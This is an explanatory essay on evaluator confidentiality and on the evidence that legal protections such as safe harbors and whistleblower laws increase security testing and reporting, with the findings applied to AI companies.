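The reasons for restricting employees' leaks also apply to much of what evaluators see. Anthropic's answer is to let evaluators read sensitive material in confidence and publish their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes a similar case, adding that outsiders would need experts to interpret much of the evidence anyway. American law keeps secret most of what bank supervisors find about individual banks, which offers some support for this approach.

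Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator may also need to hide its test questions from the developer. A developer that had seen them could train its next model to answer them correctly without making it any safer.

Evaluators may also have to accept confidentiality to get access. If they could publish whatever they saw, a cautious company would show them less, and their public reports might be longer but cover less important evidence.

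In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues that a confidential verdict is worth little while nobody agrees on how to measure the risk. She accepts that outsiders must trust an evaluator not to lie, but thinks they should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and rival companies can copy methods that work. Readers can also tell which evaluators are too lenient, which protects stricter ones from losing work to them.

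The comparison with bank supervision is weaker than it looks for the same reason. A supervisor can keep findings secret because the government can act on them, for example by ordering the bank to change its practices. METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, so most of its influence comes from publishing its findings.

Cotra concedes that perfect transparency is impossible. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but did not include its prompts or code. Some redaction will therefore remain, so it matters who controls it. METR was able to state in its report on four companies that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. SB 813 contains a stricter rule, but only for documents that verification organizations send to the state. An organization that redacts a document must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as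 it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. If access agreements applied the same rule to evaluations, a court or regulator could later check whether a company had removed trade secrets or information that was merely embarrassing.

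## Does legal protection change how much testing and reporting is done?

Supporters of safe harbors and whistleblower laws argue that more problems would become known if testers and employees were protected, because fear keeps them quiet. Evidence of fear doesn't prove that protection works, since researchers may publish despite fearing a lawsuit, or may lack the time, money or access to run a test even without that fear. Studies of outside testers mostly measure fear, and the best studies of the effects of protection are about employees.

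### Surveys of security researchers

In 2015 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, brought together companies and researchers to study how people disclose security flaws, and one of the working groups surveyed 414 researchers. According to NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016), 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% said they generally coordinated with someone, and only 4% typically kept flaws to themselves. The working group wrote that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it might change how researchers disclosed. More than a quarter of the researchers had published a flaw because the company missed a deadline for responding, which has little to do with the law.

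Anyone could take the survey, which the organizers advertised through the press, social media and personal contacts. Respondents therefore selected themselves, and people with bad experiences had more reason to take part. The organizers said they expected this bias.

*Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) surveyed people who had posted on security mailing lists. Of the 1,369 people invited, 110 gave usable answers. About half of the 110 had feared legal action over their research, and about a quarter of the sample said that fear had made them change or abandon a project. Companies or copyright owners had threatened 22% of respondents with legal action, and two respondents had been defendants in court.

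The researchers listed legal concerns among five possible reasons for not studying a product, in random order, to avoid leading respondents. The other reasons included a lack of computing equipment and a project that would take too long. Respondents were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the average of the other four. 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular product. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also agreed, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

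Only 8% of those invited gave usable answers. If none of the other invitees had feared legal action, the overall share who had would be about 4% rather than half. The true figure is probably between the two. The mailing lists could also have led to an underestimate, because researchers who had quit the field after a threat were less likely to post on them.

In a newer survey, *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, who again volunteered, how they had responded to any threats. Of those who had received legal threats, 63% did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected what they did. These results are compatible because someone with a finished report has already done the work and may resent pressure to withdraw it, while someone still choosing a topic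 can quietly pick a safer one.

### What researchers say in interviews

Interviews are better at showing how fear changes a decision. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who help researchers in legal trouble. Some researchers had abandoned projects or withheld results. Others had stockpiled flaws they found, telling nobody, not even the manufacturer. *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group, adds that three had received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence.

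The study cannot show how common these reactions are, because it was about experience of legal risk and everyone in the researcher group had some. It does help explain why one narrow reform might achieve little. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk, including the CFAA and the DMCA. An exemption from copyright law does not protect researchers who break a website's terms of service, and some participants said the existing exemption had not fully relieved their worries even about copyright.

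*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) reports that many academics don't consider legal risk, or assume that their university's ethics board has dealt with it. A new safe harbor is unlikely to change what these researchers study, although it might protect them if they later face legal action.

The evidence on AI researchers is more limited. Neither the suspensions Longpre's group collected nor the Copyright Office's review of the AI exemption request shows what share of AI researchers avoid a company's models out of fear, or whether they fear a lawsuit more than losing an account.

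### Before and after a new protection

Comparing the number of reported flaws before and after a legal protection takes effect can mislead. The copyright exemption for most security research took effect in October 2016. The standard public catalog of software flaws, known as CVE, recorded about 6,400 flaws that year and more than 14,000 in 2017. But the catalog's operators had made it easier to request an entry and had let more organizations assign entries, which probably explains most of the jump. Many of the flaws were also in software that researchers could study without breaking any digital lock. A convincing study would compare products that researchers could test only under the exemption with similar products they could always test.

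The evidence on disclosure policies is somewhat better. In November 2016, the U.S. Defense Department invited outsiders to report flaws in its public websites, and by March 2024 it had processed 50,000 reports. Before the policy, outsiders who probed a military website risked prosecution, so most of those reports would probably not have arrived without the policy. But the total doesn't show how much of the testing was new, since some researchers may have spent less time on other targets.

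Gamero-Garrido's team also ran an experiment in which four researchers asked 75 technology companies for permission to test a product. The team had 53 results after excluding cases where the request may not have arrived or a procedural problem ended the exchange. Academics received permission from 13 of 33 companies, and independent researchers from 2 of 20. Companies with a published disclosure policy agreed more often than those without one, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Academics also made 15 of the 18 requests that went to companies with policies, so those companies may have agreed more often because of who was asking.

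Anti-SLAPP laws are even harder to evaluate, because their main benefit would be critical reports that would otherwise have been withdrawn. Lawsuit counts are a poor measure of this, since a good law might discourage companies from suing but also encourage critics to publish bolder reports, which could lead to more suits. *Sharper Image* showed that early dismissal can save a tester money, but it didn't show that California's law led to more critical reporting, because Consumers Union had been publishing harsh reviews for decades before the law passed.

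A study of nondisclosure agreements comes closer to measuring a change in what people say. The economists Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr looked at three states that restricted the use of these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. Employees' online reviews of their employers became more negative, compared with reviews in other states. The reviewers were anonymous and spent only a few minutes, so the result may not apply to someone deciding whether to publish a six-month investigation under her own name.

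### Workplace safety complaints

Comparing states with strong and weak whistleblower laws can mislead too, because a state with strong laws may also have more unions or stricter inspectors. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) avoided this problem by studying unemployment benefits. When a state sharply raises its benefits, workers who lose their jobs lose less money, but their workplaces are no more dangerous than before. If safety complaints then rise more there than in other states, a likely reason is that being fired would cost workers less.

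Complaints to the safety regulator did rise, and so did the violations and penalties that followed, so the extra complaints were not just baseless ones from people who had less to lose. The increase was concentrated in companies where retaliation seemed more likely, such as those with poor employee relations. This supports the explanation that fear of retaliation had discouraged complaints, because a general change in the state's economy or politics should have affected good employers too.

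A seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints to workplace regulators by 36.9%. This estimate is extrapolated from the effect of benefits to a hypothetical law. Real anti-retaliation laws require workers to file a claim and wait, sometimes for years, so they would probably increase complaints by less.

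*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) studies what happened as American states began, at different times, to forbid employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially where states adopted the rule, and the paper attributes 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to it. Because the rule protected injury claims as well as whistleblowing, some of the improvement may have occurred because employers expected to pay for more injuries. The study is still the strongest evidence here that protection can reduce harm as well as increase reporting.

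### Whistleblower rewards in finance

In financial cases, the government often pays whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in industries without such rewards. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs in other ways. For example, many hospital employees can see false bills.

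The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money the Securities and Exchange Commission collects in larger cases. Tips rose from about 3,000 in the 2012 financial year to about 25,000 in 2024, but two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. A better test of the Act's effect is whether fraud declined. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the Act had reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, compared with companies where state laws already offered something similar. Because the Act combined rewards with protection from retaliation, this estimate doesn't isolate the effect of protection.

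### People who stay quiet despite the law

Even with legal protection, whistleblowers often end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. In 82% of the cases where Dyck and his coauthors could identify the employee, that person reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties changed. NELP, a workers' rights group, found in *Exposing Wage Theft Without Fear* that retaliation was a persistent problem even in the six states with the most complete protections for minimum-wage complaints. NELP interviewed people who handle such cases, who hear mostly about the failures but also know how the laws work in practice.

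Some fears that discourage reporting come from outside employment law. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* links immigration enforcement to fewer worker complaints and worse workplace safety. A right to back pay is of little use to a worker who expects a complaint to end in deportation. Many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer, so if they were dismissed they could lose their right to stay, even if they later won a retaliation case.

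Outside researchers also depend on companies. Two researchers agreed to help Gamero-Garrido's team request permission, which only required them to send polite letters. They then withdrew because they feared retribution from companies, some of which helped fund their projects. Longpre and colleagues argued that the risk of losing an account may be enough to deter AI researchers from running a test, because they need the same account for other work.

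Practical help may matter as much as a new statute. Lawyers told Park and Thomas that some companies dropped a threat as soon as a lawyer stepped in for the researcher. University lawyers were less dependable because they represent the university. In Doe and Whittaker's survey, some people retracted work because their employer refused to fight, regardless of what they wanted to do.

### What happened to curl's bug reports

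More reports also mean more work for the people who check them. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl paid for reports of security flaws from April 2019 until January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the program had confirmed 87 flaws and paid out more than $100,000. More than 15% of submissions used to be genuine, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were, largely because people were sending plausible nonsense written by AI. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person team for between half an hour and three hours.

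Stenberg suspected that the money attracted many of these reports, and submissions fell after he ended the rewards. But curl had switched reporting websites at the same time, so ending the payments may not have been the only cause. In March it returned to the old site, still without rewards. By May, according to *The pressure* (2026), reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate, more than one a day, and their quality was much higher. People were now using better AI tools to find real flaws. The team was more overworked than ever, and from October 26 it asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public so that others could help, as *Scrutinize our assessments* explains.

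Legal protection had almost nothing to do with this. Anyone can download curl's code and test it at home, so researchers faced little legal risk before, during or after the bounty. The case shows that reports can multiply quickly when testing is easy, and that even good reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. A large AI company can hire more reviewers than curl can, but it may need longer to check each report because rare AI flaws are hard to reproduce.

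### Applying the evidence to AI companies

People report more when reporting threatens their livelihood less. Of the findings, this is the most likely to carry over to AI employees, though the size of the effect probably won't. A few hundred dollars a week in benefits matters to a factory worker, but not much to an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares. The engineer may also worry that the few other companies doing similar work won't hire her, and reinstatement at her old job doesn't fix that. The factory worker's complaint went to an agency that could send an inspector and impose a fine, but an AI employee's report may go to an office with no power to order a change, so more reports would not necessarily make the product safer.

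The workplace studies are a poor guide for outside evaluators, whose main loss is usually access. Companies could provide better evidence. HackerOne's customers can adopt its AI safe harbor at different times, so a researcher could compare confirmed AI flaws at early adopters with those at companies that had not yet adopted it. But early adopters may already have been expanding their testing programs, which would exaggerate the safe harbor's apparent effect.

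A lottery would solve that problem. Suppose an AI company has 100 places in a program that guarantees researchers' accounts, and 300 qualified people apply. The company could ask all 300 what they plan to test, choose 100 at random, and check a year later what each applicant completed and published. The 200 not chosen would show how much testing happens without the guarantee, including which planned projects they dropped.
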